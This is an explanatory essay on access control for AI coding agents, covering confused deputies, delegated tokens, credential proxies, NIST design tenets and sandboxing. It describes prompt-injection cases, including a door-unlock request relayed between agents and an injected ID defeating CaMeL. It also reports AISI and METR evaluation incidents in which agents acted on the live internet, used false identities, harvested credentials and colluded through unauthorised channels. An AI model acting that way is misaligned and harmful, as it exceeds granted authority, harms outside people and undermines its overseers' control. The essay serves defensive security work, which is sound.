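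In the confused deputy problem, a program uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article about an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in its own system folder, so the engineers gave it permission to write to that folder. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

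One user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the company's billing file, which was in the same folder as the compiler. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The access check worked as designed, because the request came from the compiler. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. Refusing every file name in that folder would block people with good reasons to write there. Refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. The engineers added a way for the compiler to state whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities.

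Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain why access lists cannot work this way. In a list-based system, a program names a resource and the system looks up the permission separately, so a privileged program can end up using its own permission on a resource that someone else named. The lists also identify user accounts, because administrators need a fairly stable set of names to manage. Miller and colleagues knew of no list-based system that treated each running program as a separate party. If a company starts hundreds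 of short agent sessions a day under a few accounts, the lists can't distinguish between sessions that share an account. Hardy worked for a company that built a capability-based operating system, and Miller and colleagues also argue for that approach, but the incident at Tymshare shows the problem whether or not one accepts their remedy.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem with AI agents in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. They gave a trusted agent access to a house's door lock and gave a web search agent no access to it. Hidden instructions told the search agent to ask the trusted agent to unlock the front door, and the trusted agent unlocked it. Hostile text in a search result could trigger the same request.

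Capabilities would help less with an agent than with Hardy's compiler. The compiler had separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right authority. An agent's prompt mixes the user's request with text from strangers, and nobody can reliably tell which sentence led to a command. Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to set each task's authority, preferably before the agent reads any outside text.

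### Valid access outside the task

OpenAI writes, "A runtime credential is not task authority." An agent can have the right person's authority and still use it for the wrong task, as when the invoice agent tried to renew a subscription.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a similar example. A company lets an agent write anywhere on its devices to install security updates. An insider asks the agent to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. Better use of existing controls would have prevented this, since an update agent does not need to write to the logs. The subscription case is harder to prevent because that agent needs the payment system to do its job.

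A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how far agents can go with access they already have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber security exercise across seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, on the live internet, that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

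The agents stayed inside their sandbox, the enforced boundary around the files, processes and network that their code could reach. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools. The code-hosting site had no way to check whether a new account's activity was part of an exercise.

AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, mostly in one connected episode, and the other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts therefore can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, since some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions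 they needed. AISI now intends to justify each grant of internet access and to restrict it more finely.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, where an agent defeats the controls around it. Stronger containment would not prevent an authority failure if the company deliberately allowed the access involved. Bhushan suggests that authority should narrow each time one program passes work to another, and that each decision should take the task into account.

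Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent's tasks because nobody knows them in advance. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with asking an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs to read it but no longer needs to write. The system could clear the agent's memory before working out new permissions, but the agent would lose useful context. If the system keeps the memory, text from strangers may influence the new permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

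Ji and colleagues define *T_q* as the smallest set of actions that fulfils a user's request *q*. An agent exceeds its privilege whenever it takes an action outside *T_q*. This definition covers both the subscription and the public comment, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that *T_q* is often unknown in advance. A company has to approximate it with rules, and the agent can still do harm wherever those rules allow more than the task needs.

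### What a program's text can reveal

If permissions cannot express exactly what a task allows, reviewing each script before it runs can help catch and reject obviously harmful ones. However, review cannot determine in general whether a script is harmful.

No checker can read any program and always predict correctly whether it will send data out. If one existed, a programmer could write a script that runs the checker on the script's own text, then sends data only if the checker predicts that it won't. Whatever the checker predicted about this script would be wrong. This argument adapts one that Alan Turing published in 1936. A checker can avoid missing harmful programs by rejecting everything it can't prove safe, but it will then also reject many useful scripts.

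Ordinary scripts are hard to analyse for simpler reasons. A one-line script can download a file and run it, and reading that line doesn't show what the file does. The ping command in the Claude Code attack was harmless except for the hostname it contained. An agent also writes a new program at each step, so there is no finished program to analyse beforehand.

Analysis works better when the code can only use a small set of well-understood tools. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent writes a program to complete the task. Software can then trace how data would move through that program before allowing it to act.

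Even then, a correct plan can contain a bad value. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL on a request to grant a homeowner's daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The system planned the right two steps, reading the message and granting access. But an attacker had added text with a different ID to the message, and the system let the attacker in.

### Tracking data from one action to the next

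Under ordinary access control, anyone who can read a file can usually pass its contents on. Mandatory access control limits this with labels on data and programs, and with rules that users and their programs cannot change. Information-flow tracking makes the labels follow the data, so a summary of a confidential file is also labeled confidential.

In the refund example, the company could label the refunds table as customer data and forbid customer data from reaching public pages. Everything the agent wrote after reading the table would carry the label, so the harness would refuse to post the comment. The rule covers the combination of reading the table and posting publicly, which the database and the code-hosting site could not check separately.

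The drawback is that labels spread quickly. Because nobody can tell which part of the prompt influenced a sentence, even the comment "fixed, thanks" would carry the label. A person would have to approve the comment, or the harness would have to start a new agent that had never read the table.

Ji and colleagues built a system of this kind, SEAgent, and published their study in January 2026. SEAgent labels every tool by what it acts on (local, external or physical), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal. It also labels agents and document collections. As the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

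One rule blocks any sensitive write or execute action that follows from untrusted outside content. Another blocks the email tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. SEAgent clears the agent's context and the graph after each request so that an old web search doesn't make a later, unrelated action look suspicious. A memory component brings back earlier material when needed, along with its history.

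The researchers compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that separates tools from each other. They tested how the agents handled attacks with AgentDojo, which includes 74 tools for banking, travel and office work. They measured usefulness on ordinary tasks with API-Bank, which has 52 tools and 214 tasks, by counting how often the agent made the correct tool call with the correct details.

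| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Correct calls, one-tool tasks | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct calls, two-tool tasks | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
| Harmless tasks wrongly flagged, three or more tools | Not applicable | 5.88% | 5.13% |
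| Correct calls, original multi-turn version of API-Bank | 72.97% | Not tested | 68.29% |

The middle rows come from a version of API-Bank that the researchers rewrote so that each task fits in one request. In the original version, with SEAgent's memory component switched on, the average score fell by less than five points, but the score on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50%. SEAgent therefore stopped the attacks with a small average drop in performance but a large drop on some tasks.

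The attack result depends on accurate labels. The researchers had a model label the tools and then checked the labels by hand. SEAgent wrongly flagged only two harmless tasks, both of which involved looking something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent this, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also remove some protection. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers. For the confused deputy attack, the researchers found no large test and showed only that SEAgent blocks the door-lock example. They also assume that agents exceed their privileges only when hostile text prompts them to, but AISI's exercise is a counterexample.

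SEAgent labels whole tools, which creates a further problem for coding agents. The shell can do almost anything, so a careful team would label it highly sensitive. The rule about untrusted content would then stop the agent from running any command after it had read the public issue, making the refund task impossible. If the team relaxed the rule, one script could read the refunds table and post the comment, and the graph would show only a single use of the shell. To cover this case, tracking has to work at a lower level, following the files and network connections that a script opens.

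### How far the positions differ

Anthropic argues that the harness and the execution environment, meaning the place where the code runs and the limits around it, determine what an agent can do when something goes wrong. In its example, a model falls for the same prompt injection in a tight sandbox and in an environment with broad file access and stored credentials, but the consequences differ. Anthropic reports no experiment to support this, and a company that sells models has some interest in shifting attention away from them. But the argument fits the refunds leak, the ping attack and the AISI runs, which all depended on where the code could send things.

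OpenAI concludes, "Policy permission is not enough." It still recommends checks at the resource itself, and putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, a payment system would enforce its own spending threshold. OpenAI also notes that cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way.

The existing frameworks the six agencies have in mind cover more than data permissions, so they disagree less than they may appear to. They recommend isolating agents and requiring a person's approval for actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, including outgoing network connections. They also say that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than anything OpenAI or Anthropic proposes. Several companies that discussed prompt injection in their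 replies to NIST also asked for at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model.

So none of them claims that data permissions alone are enough. A company with good data permissions should keep them and also limit what running code can reach. The table separates these two kinds of control.

| | Control or need | What it means for running code |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over unchanged | Checks by the system that holds the data | The database refuses changes from a read-only account, whoever wrote the script |
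| Carries over unchanged | Limits on which tables, rows and columns an account can read | The agent's account can read the refunds table and no others |
| Carries over unchanged | Business rules in the system that acts | The payment system enforces its own limit, and the repository requires a reviewer |
| Needs changing | Least privilege | Access follows the current task instead of a person's whole job |
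| Needs changing | Identity | Records distinguish the person, the agent and the task |
| Needs changing | Timing of permission checks | The system checks again at each request instead of relying on an approval from start-up |
| Needs changing | Access reviews | Reviewers consider permissions in combination, such as a private read with a public write |
| Needs changing | Data labels | Labels follow the data through prompts and scripts instead of staying on the original file |
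| No data counterpart | Limits on outgoing connections | The script can contact only the addresses that the task needs |
| No data counterpart | Separation from the user's own files and programs | The script can't use whatever else the user has on the machine |
| No data counterpart | Limits on computing time and cost | A faulty loop stops before it ties up the machine or runs up a large bill |
| No data counterpart | A way to stop running code | Somebody can end the script as well as cancel its credentials |

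## Giving the agent and its code an identity and credentials

A database can limit an account to one table, but the limit has no effect if the agent's script connects under a different account. In the refund example, a script on the developer's laptop would normally log in as the developer. A company therefore has to choose which identity an agent and its code use to make requests, give them a credential for that identity, and avoid leaving more powerful credentials where they can use them.

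### Borrowed, separate and combined identities

An identity is the name a system uses to decide whether to allow a request, and to record it. An agent can use the login of the person who started it, have its own identity, or make requests that carry both names.

Letting an agent borrow a developer's login takes no preparation, because everything that works for the developer immediately works for the agent. But if rows disappear from the refunds table overnight, the database's log shows the developer's login whether the developer or the agent deleted them. The developer can't prove it was the agent, and somebody who deleted the rows on purpose could blame the agent. Shared logins therefore lack non-repudiation, which means that a person or program can't credibly deny something it did. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about mistakes in early agent deployments, calls credential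 sharing "a bad idea in all contexts", mainly because it destroys this accountability.

The choice between the other two depends on whom the agent is working for, according to Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), an interview with Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax. If the agent does a job for the business, Thakker would give it its own identity, with permissions for that job only. An agent that sorts support tickets, for example, works across every customer's tickets and belongs to no single employee, so it should run under its own identity, with permission only to read the queue and change labels and routing.

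If the agent does a task for one person, Thakker would still give it its own identity but add the person's identity to each request, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. This usually applies to an agent that changes a company's servers and networks, because it works for a particular engineer. Thakker would also separate the permission to propose a change from the permission to apply it, so the agent can prepare the change but a colleague still has to review it.

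| Identity | Whose permissions apply | What the database's log might record | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's login | The developer's | "Developer read refunds" | Neither kind of work; Thakker rules it out |
| The agent's own | The agent's | "Refund agent read refunds" | A job for the business |
| Both | Only what both allow | "Refund agent read refunds for developer" | A task for one person |

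An agent that works for individuals under its own identity alone becomes a confused deputy. If the agent can read the payroll table and a developer can't, the developer can get the data by asking the agent. If the agent's requests also include the developer's identity, the database can refuse any that the developer could not have made directly.

A separate account does little good if its permissions are too broad. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team that hurriedly launches a procurement assistant on an existing service account, meant for programs rather than people, with wide purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond the assistant's authority, contracts renewed at outdated prices and changed bank details for suppliers. Investigators have chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs, but none of these clearly shows what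 happened. The scenario is hypothetical, but reusing an old account is an easy shortcut. Bradshaw also recommends that every agent answer to a named human sponsor.

A company that creates an identity for each agent also needs to maintain those identities and have a routine for removing them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, set out to extend its framework of identity risks to agents and found that it needed a new one. An agent may exist for seconds, and anyone can copy it. Its identity can remain after the agent is gone, leaving a working credential that nobody watches. An agent's abilities can also grow while its permissions stay the same, which the group calls identity drift.

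Neither Thakker nor NIST reports a trial that compares these arrangements. The argument about logs holds without one, because an investigator can't recover a distinction that no system recorded. NIST favors something close to the combined identity. It wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

The combined identity is awkward when one agent serves several people, such as an assistant in a team's group chat. The harness would have to treat each person's request as a separate task with its own permissions, and keep material from one task out of the next. Booth and colleagues raised a related problem in February. An agent may combine facts from several sources into an answer that the person who asked isn't entitled to see, even if they are entitled to see each source.

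### How delegation works

Delegation means giving someone else limited authority to act on one's behalf. Software usually delegates authority with a token, a credential that a trusted system issues after checking who is asking. The token typically specifies what the holder may do and when the permission ends. OAuth 2.0, the most widely used standard for this, lets a photo-printing website open a customer's online album without learning the customer's password. The software that issues the tokens is called an authorization server.

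In the refund example, delegation starts when the developer gives the agent the task. The harness, or a separate service that launches agents, records who asked, which agent will do the work, what the work is and which resources it needs. It should record this before the agent opens the public issue.

The authorization server then issues a token that ties together the user, the agent and the task. The developer proves who they are by signing in as usual. The agent's program needs its own proof, and a stored password would be another secret that an attacker could steal. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) instead gives each workload, or running program, a cryptographic identity. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about the program and the machine it runs on before issuing that identity.

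Nexora, a website about AI governance, proposes a token with five fields: the user, the agent, the permitted actions, the task, and a fingerprint of the model, prompt and tools in use. The fingerprint would help with identity drift, because an agent with a new tool would no longer match it. The fields for user, agent and permitted actions are standard, but a company would have to define the other two itself and program its systems to read them.

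The agent's program should exchange this token for a narrower one instead of sending it straight to the database. The new token might allow only reading the refunds table in the test database for ten minutes. The OAuth token exchange standard, RFC 8693, defines how to request the exchange but not how narrow the new token should be, so the company has to write that policy. The standard allows both impersonation, where the new token names only the user and so brings back the problem of the borrowed login, and delegation, where it names the user and the agent. A company that installs token exchange without choosing delegation could still end up with logs that don't mention the agent.

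To open the pull request later, the agent's program makes another exchange and gets a token that works only for the code-hosting site. The database and the code-hosting site would each reject the other's token.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a similar arrangement in which a credential broker issues the narrow tokens. The broker checks each request against the most access the application may ever grant, then issues a token for the task and ties it to a private key that only that copy of the agent holds.

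When the script connects, the database checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, is meant for this database and covers the action. It then applies its own rules. Anyone who has an ordinary bearer token can use it, but if the token is tied to a key, the caller must also prove that it has the key. OAuth does this with Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which NIST says can mitigate many token thefts. Thakker suggests tying a token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy won't work elsewhere.

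The token stops working when it expires or when someone revokes it, but expiry is more dependable in practice. Many systems check a token's digital signature without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but these systems may not detect that a token has been revoked, and would then accept it until it expires. A ten-minute lifetime therefore also limits how long a revoked token can be used.

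Under the Cloud Security Alliance's model, an agent whose task outlasts its token can renew the token before it expires but can never widen its permissions. Every renewal is logged, and the number of renewals is limited. If the agent discovers that it also needs the customers table, it has to ask for new authority. SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, argues that such a request should go to a human approver or another authorised agent, and should make sense to someone who hasn't followed the session. "Read the customers table, read-only, for ten minutes, to find why refund totals differ" would meet that test, unlike "allow access?"

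Delegation gets harder when agents pass work to each other. If the refund agent asks a second agent to check the calculation, and that agent queries the database, the database may receive only the second agent's credential. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from the authorization company Permit.io, says existing OAuth patterns can handle a single step from user to agent to resource if a company implements them carefully. Over several steps, the user's limits disappear unless the designers pass them along and check them each time. Permit.io sells software for such checks, but NIST describes the same gap and points to a specification called Transaction Tokens, which aims to pass the limits along and narrow them at each handover.

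### Where the standards stand

Most of the pieces for the one-step case exist, and some are older than today's agents. The newer work is mainly about crossing from one system or agent to another.

| Standard | Its part in the refund example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens with limited permissions | In wide use; version 2.1 was still a draft in February 2026 |
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Swaps the task's token for a narrower one | Published in 2020 |
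| DPoP | Makes a stolen token useless without its key | Published in 2023 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Expresses a detailed request, such as one table for reading | Published in 2023 |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Prove which program is asking | In use; NIST is considering them for its agent project |
| Model Context Protocol authorization | Governs how the agent's program gets a token for a remote tool | In use; follows the OAuth 2.1 draft |
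| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) | Would carry the agent's identity between systems | Emerging, according to NIST in August 2026 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Would let a company's sign-in system vouch for the user to another service | Emerging, according to NIST in August 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | Would carry the user's limits from one agent to the next | In development |

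The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to other software, uses OAuth for permissions. Its June 2025 version requires a remote tool to accept only tokens issued for that tool, and forbids the tool to pass the agent's token to another service. Thakker explains that forwarding a token is dangerous because every program that receives it becomes another place to steal it.

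The MCP authorization rules leave two gaps for coding agents. Authorization is optional, so a company can't assume that every MCP tool enforces it. The rules also apply only to connections over the web. A tool that the harness starts as a program on the same machine is supposed to get its credentials from its environment, often a settings file. MCP therefore does little on a developer's laptop to limit the ambient authority that makes an agent's scripts dangerous.

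### Effective access in the refund example

The effect of delegation is easier to see with numbers, which are invented here for illustration. Suppose the developer can read 40 tables in the company's databases, the agent's role covers 12, and the task needs 1, the refunds table. A request should succeed only if the developer, the agent and the task are all allowed to make it. Effective access is therefore the intersection of the three lists, meaning the tables that appear on all of them:

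effective access = user's tables ∩ agent's tables ∩ task's tables

Suppose also that 3 of the agent's 12 tables belong to the finance department and the developer can't access them. The developer and the agent then have 9 tables in common, and the task reduces this to 1. If the refunds table were one of the 3 finance tables, effective access would be 0 tables and the script would fail. It should fail, because otherwise the developer could use the agent to read data that the finance department had withheld.

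If the token leaks just after the authorization server issues it, one crude measure of the exposure is the number of tables it gives access to multiplied by the minutes it remains valid.

| Leaked credential | Tables | Minutes valid | Table-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's access, 8-hour token | 40 | 480 | 19,200 |
| Agent's own access, 8-hour token | 12 | 480 | 5,760 |
| Developer and agent combined, 8-hour token | 9 | 480 | 4,320 |
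| Task only, 8-hour token | 1 | 480 | 480 |
| Developer's access, 10-minute token | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Task only, 10-minute token | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Cutting the token's lifetime from 8 hours to 10 minutes reduces the exposure by a factor of 48, and narrowing its access from 40 tables to 1 reduces it by a factor of 40. Together, the two changes reduce the exposure from 19,200 table-minutes to 10, a factor of 1,920.

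That figure overstates the benefit of a short lifetime, because a program can copy a table in seconds. The 10-minute token with the developer's access scores slightly better than the 8-hour token for the task alone, but a thief who acts immediately gets 40 tables with the 10-minute token and 1 with the 8-hour token. A short lifetime mainly protects against a thief who finds the token later. This is a common danger, since NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in settings files, notes and logs. A company that can't do both at once should probably narrow the access before it shortens the lifetime, at least where the data is sensitive and an attacker may already be running code.

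Renewal also extends how long hostile code can have access. A three-hour task with 10-minute tokens uses 18 of them in a row, and hostile code that stays on the machine can use each new token as it arrives, so it has access for three hours. The table applies only to a token that someone copies and uses elsewhere. Thakker calls a refresh token, a credential for getting new tokens, "a long-lived secret by another name" when it is kept in the same environment. If the machine holds one, the short lifetime of the other tokens hardly matters.

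All of these figures assume that the script can't find a credential with broader access. If the developer's saved password is still on the laptop, a script can use it instead of its narrow token to log in as the developer and read all 40 tables. NIST warns that an agent running under a local user account can impersonate the user and use the user's broad access, and that this arrangement encourages people to keep fixed credentials in local files. It also expects that agents with strictly limited permissions will sometimes search for forgotten credentials that would give them more access.

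This has already happened. Kantara's John Fiske cited a case in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cyber security evaluations. According to Biometric Update, an independent investigation by the research organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had set up an unauthorised communication channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other. Agents in a cyber security evaluation are looking for ways in, so the case is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do this. But it shows that any usable credential an agent can reach belongs on the list of what the agent can access, even if the credential was meant for someone else.

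### Proxies that keep the secret away from the code

Even a narrow token can leak if the code holds it, and some services accept only a fixed API key, which NIST describes as giving broad access to a service without proving who is using it. A credential proxy deals with both problems. It sits between the agent's code and outside services and adds the credential to each outgoing request.

To open the pull request, for example, the agent's script would send its request to the proxy without a key. The proxy would identify the agent, check that the code-hosting site was an allowed destination and obtain a short-lived credential for that one call. It would then attach the credential, forward the request and pass back the reply. Thakker told Help Net Security that the strongest set-ups combine a proxy with short-lived credentials in this way, and that a proxy is the only way to keep the key from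 the agent when a service requires fixed keys.

The proxy prevents code from copying the key into a log, the project or text sent to the model. With a proxy, the settings file in the ping attack on Claude Code would not have needed to hold any keys. A proxy also shortens a successful attack, because hostile code can use it only while running in the right place, whereas a stolen fixed key works from anywhere until someone cancels it.

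A proxy that holds an agent's credentials doesn't prevent their misuse. A script that a stranger has influenced can still make any request the proxy permits. If the permitted requests include reading the refunds table and commenting on the public issue, the script can publish customers' names without access to a password. Thakker says a proxy concentrates an agent's authority rather than removing it.

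Thakker also describes four ways a poorly designed proxy can fail. A proxy that adds credentials to any request, whatever the destination, is a confused deputy, because whoever controls the code can use its authority. One that forwards the caller's own token spreads the secret it was meant to protect. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, the outside service's logs don't show which agent made a request, so the company loses the benefit of giving them separate identities. And if the secrets are stored on the same machine as the agent, they have been moved but not isolated from it. Meged found a form of this last weakness in Google's build system, where the agent could read secrets from another process on the machine. The proxy should therefore run outside the environment where the generated code runs, preferably on a separate machine.

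Some services can create new keys on request and return them in the reply. If the proxy lets a script call such a function, the script receives a credential it can copy, which the proxy is meant to prevent. For these services, the proxy's allowlist (the list of what it permits) should therefore name particular actions as well as destinations. The refund task would need only a few entries, such as reading the repository, reading the issue and opening a pull request.

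For a first deployment, a proxy is often easier to add than full delegation, because the outside services don't have to change. But a proxy restricts the agent only as much as its rules do. If it has one powerful key and a broad list of allowed destinations, the agent can do most of what the key allows, even though it never holds the key.

### NIST's design tenets

NIST is trying to turn this kind of advice into common guidance. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents working examples of security technology, runs a project on identity and authorization for agents. The project began with the paper that Booth and colleagues published in February. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached.

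On October 27, 2026, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles with co-authors from NIST and the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what they ask for in combination:

- Each agent has an identity separate from those of its users and of the systems it serves, so a company can tell which agent acted and who launched it.
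- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent is permitted to do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- A record of its actions goes into a trail that the agent can't alter and that reveals tampering.

Companies are to apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. The tenets cover both consumers' agents and agents used inside companies.

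Separating permission from decision is the most useful of these ideas for code that an agent runs. A prompt injection can change what the agent tries to do, but it should not change what the agent is permitted to do. In the refund example, a hostile issue might lead the agent to request the payroll table, but the authorization server would still compare the request with the developer's permissions, the agent's role and the recorded task. This works only if the model can't edit any of the three. If the agent writes its own task description after reading the issue, the permission again depends on the agent's judgement.

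NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and treats the tenets as parts of one design. For example, stopping a confused deputy takes delegation, least privilege, separate policy, and access decisions that always give the same answer to the same request. A company that adopts only the easiest part, such as giving each agent its own account, would improve its logs but could still have the confused deputy problem.

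Biometric Update reports that, by NIST's own account, today's standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. NIST's August post describes several places where they fall short:

- A shop or bank that receives a request from a customer's agent has little control over the agent's identity and may be unable to tell it from the customer, especially if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is working on credentials for agents that are tied to their users, but this is at an early stage.
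- Agents on people's own computers are hard to include in a central register of identities, and the industry has not settled on a standard way to deploy them.
- No standard may yet exist for asking a person's approval without wearing them down.
- Methods for carrying a user's limits through a chain of agents are still in development.

The February paper also asks how to set least privilege for unpredictable tasks and how an agent might convey what it intends. Better tokens alone won't resolve either question. A token can record that the agent may read the refunds table for a given task, but somebody still has to decide whether the task requires it. For a narrow, repeated job such as labelling issues, a person can decide once. For "fix the refund total", the company has to either guess beforehand what access the agent will need or let the agent request access as it works.

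People disagree about whether agents need extensions to existing standards or something new. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told a conference that more people favour extensions, according to Biometric Update. He also said that standards are normally much more mature by the time the NCCoE starts this kind of work. The centre is first looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing that someone has delegated authority to them.

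The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies have used for AI since an executive order in September 2026. The NCCoE now publishes material and reviews feedback as it comes in, instead of setting a fixed comment period, and it has released a summary of the comments on the February paper. It plans to publish a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratories from commercially available products. Companies giving agents credentials now will have to make most of these choices before the guide appears.

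## Confining the code while it runs

Narrow credentials limit what an agent's script can do on other systems, but not on the machine where it runs. A sandbox adds limits there, and they still hold when the model is mistaken or has followed a stranger's instructions. Whoever sets up the sandbox has to choose how strongly to isolate the code from the rest of the machine, and then which files and network addresses the code may use.

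Many developers don't run their coding agents in a sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, reports an informal survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 were running their agents in a sandbox, and 35 had never tried one. Most of the 35 had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. A third of the sample worked in security, so the share of sandbox users is probably lower among developers in general. Ubl and Arora add that the sandboxes in Claude Code and Cursor are often off by default, and that few people use them on desktop computers because they can cause compatibility problems.

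### Restrictions on an ordinary process

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and gives programs access to files, memory and the network through requests called system calls. Code that exploits a flaw in the kernel can take over the whole machine, so isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the machine's own kernel the confined code can reach.

The lightest method runs the script as an ordinary program and has the kernel refuse some of its requests. macOS does this with Seatbelt. Linux uses Landlock, which restricts access to files and network ports, and seccomp, which filters system calls. The script still shares the kernel with everything else on the machine, and it can still reach any file the rules allow it to access.

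Kernel rules apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. NVIDIA points out that if the harness checks commands instead, it can't track a command after that command starts another program.

These rules add little running time. *ActPlane* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing such rules on agents, reports that 32 active rules slowed a replay of an agent's recorded work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. The replay slowed less than the build because it included long pauses while the model produced its next step. No rule blocked anything during these tests, so they don't measure the overhead of handling a refusal.

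*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, May 2026) describes a Linux sandbox of this kind for developers' machines that needs no administrator rights. The kernel enforces rules that can be set before the script starts, such as which folders it may read. Other rules depend on what the script does, such as which address it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox, which allows the call, refuses it or carries it out on the script's behalf.

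Sandlock's supervisor can carry out a script's request itself, which prevents a known trick in which a program changes a request between the check and the action. When a script asks to connect to an address, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to connect, so a later change by the script has no effect. If Sandlock can't enforce a rule reliably, it refuses the operation. It also refuses to start on Linux versions that lack the kernel features it needs.

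Wang and Zheng measured the cost on a computer with a modest processor and 8 GB of memory:

- Running a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds, roughly 5 more than without the sandbox. Docker, the best-known container software, took about 44 times as long.
- Redis, a fast data store, handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it. Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed.
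- When the supervisor had to handle each network message, a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible beside a call to a model.

They also ran ten checks of the rules, such as reading a forbidden folder and connecting to an address that wasn't on the list, and all ten gave the result the policy required. This shows that the rules work as written, but nobody was trying to break out. Wang works for the company that publishes Sandlock, and the speed comparison covers only Docker and an unprotected machine.

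Sandlock's design assumes the kernel has no exploitable flaws. Its memory and process limits are good enough for a faulty script, but Wang and Zheng say Linux's built-in resource controls are stronger against code that deliberately tries to use up the machine's resources. They recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code from many customers on one machine. Restrictions on a process therefore suit a developer's own computer, where the most likely problems are an agent's mistake or an injected script that looks for keys.

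### Containers

A container gives a program its own set of files and its own view of processes and the network. Developers already use containers to give every copy of a program the same environment, so a team may have one ready for its agents. The code inside still makes its system calls to the kernel of the machine that runs the container.

Containers run fast and take up little room. They performed best in *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021), a wide comparison of isolation methods. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandboxes in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One of the company's machines has run at least 3,200 containers at once, compared with 800 small virtual machines.

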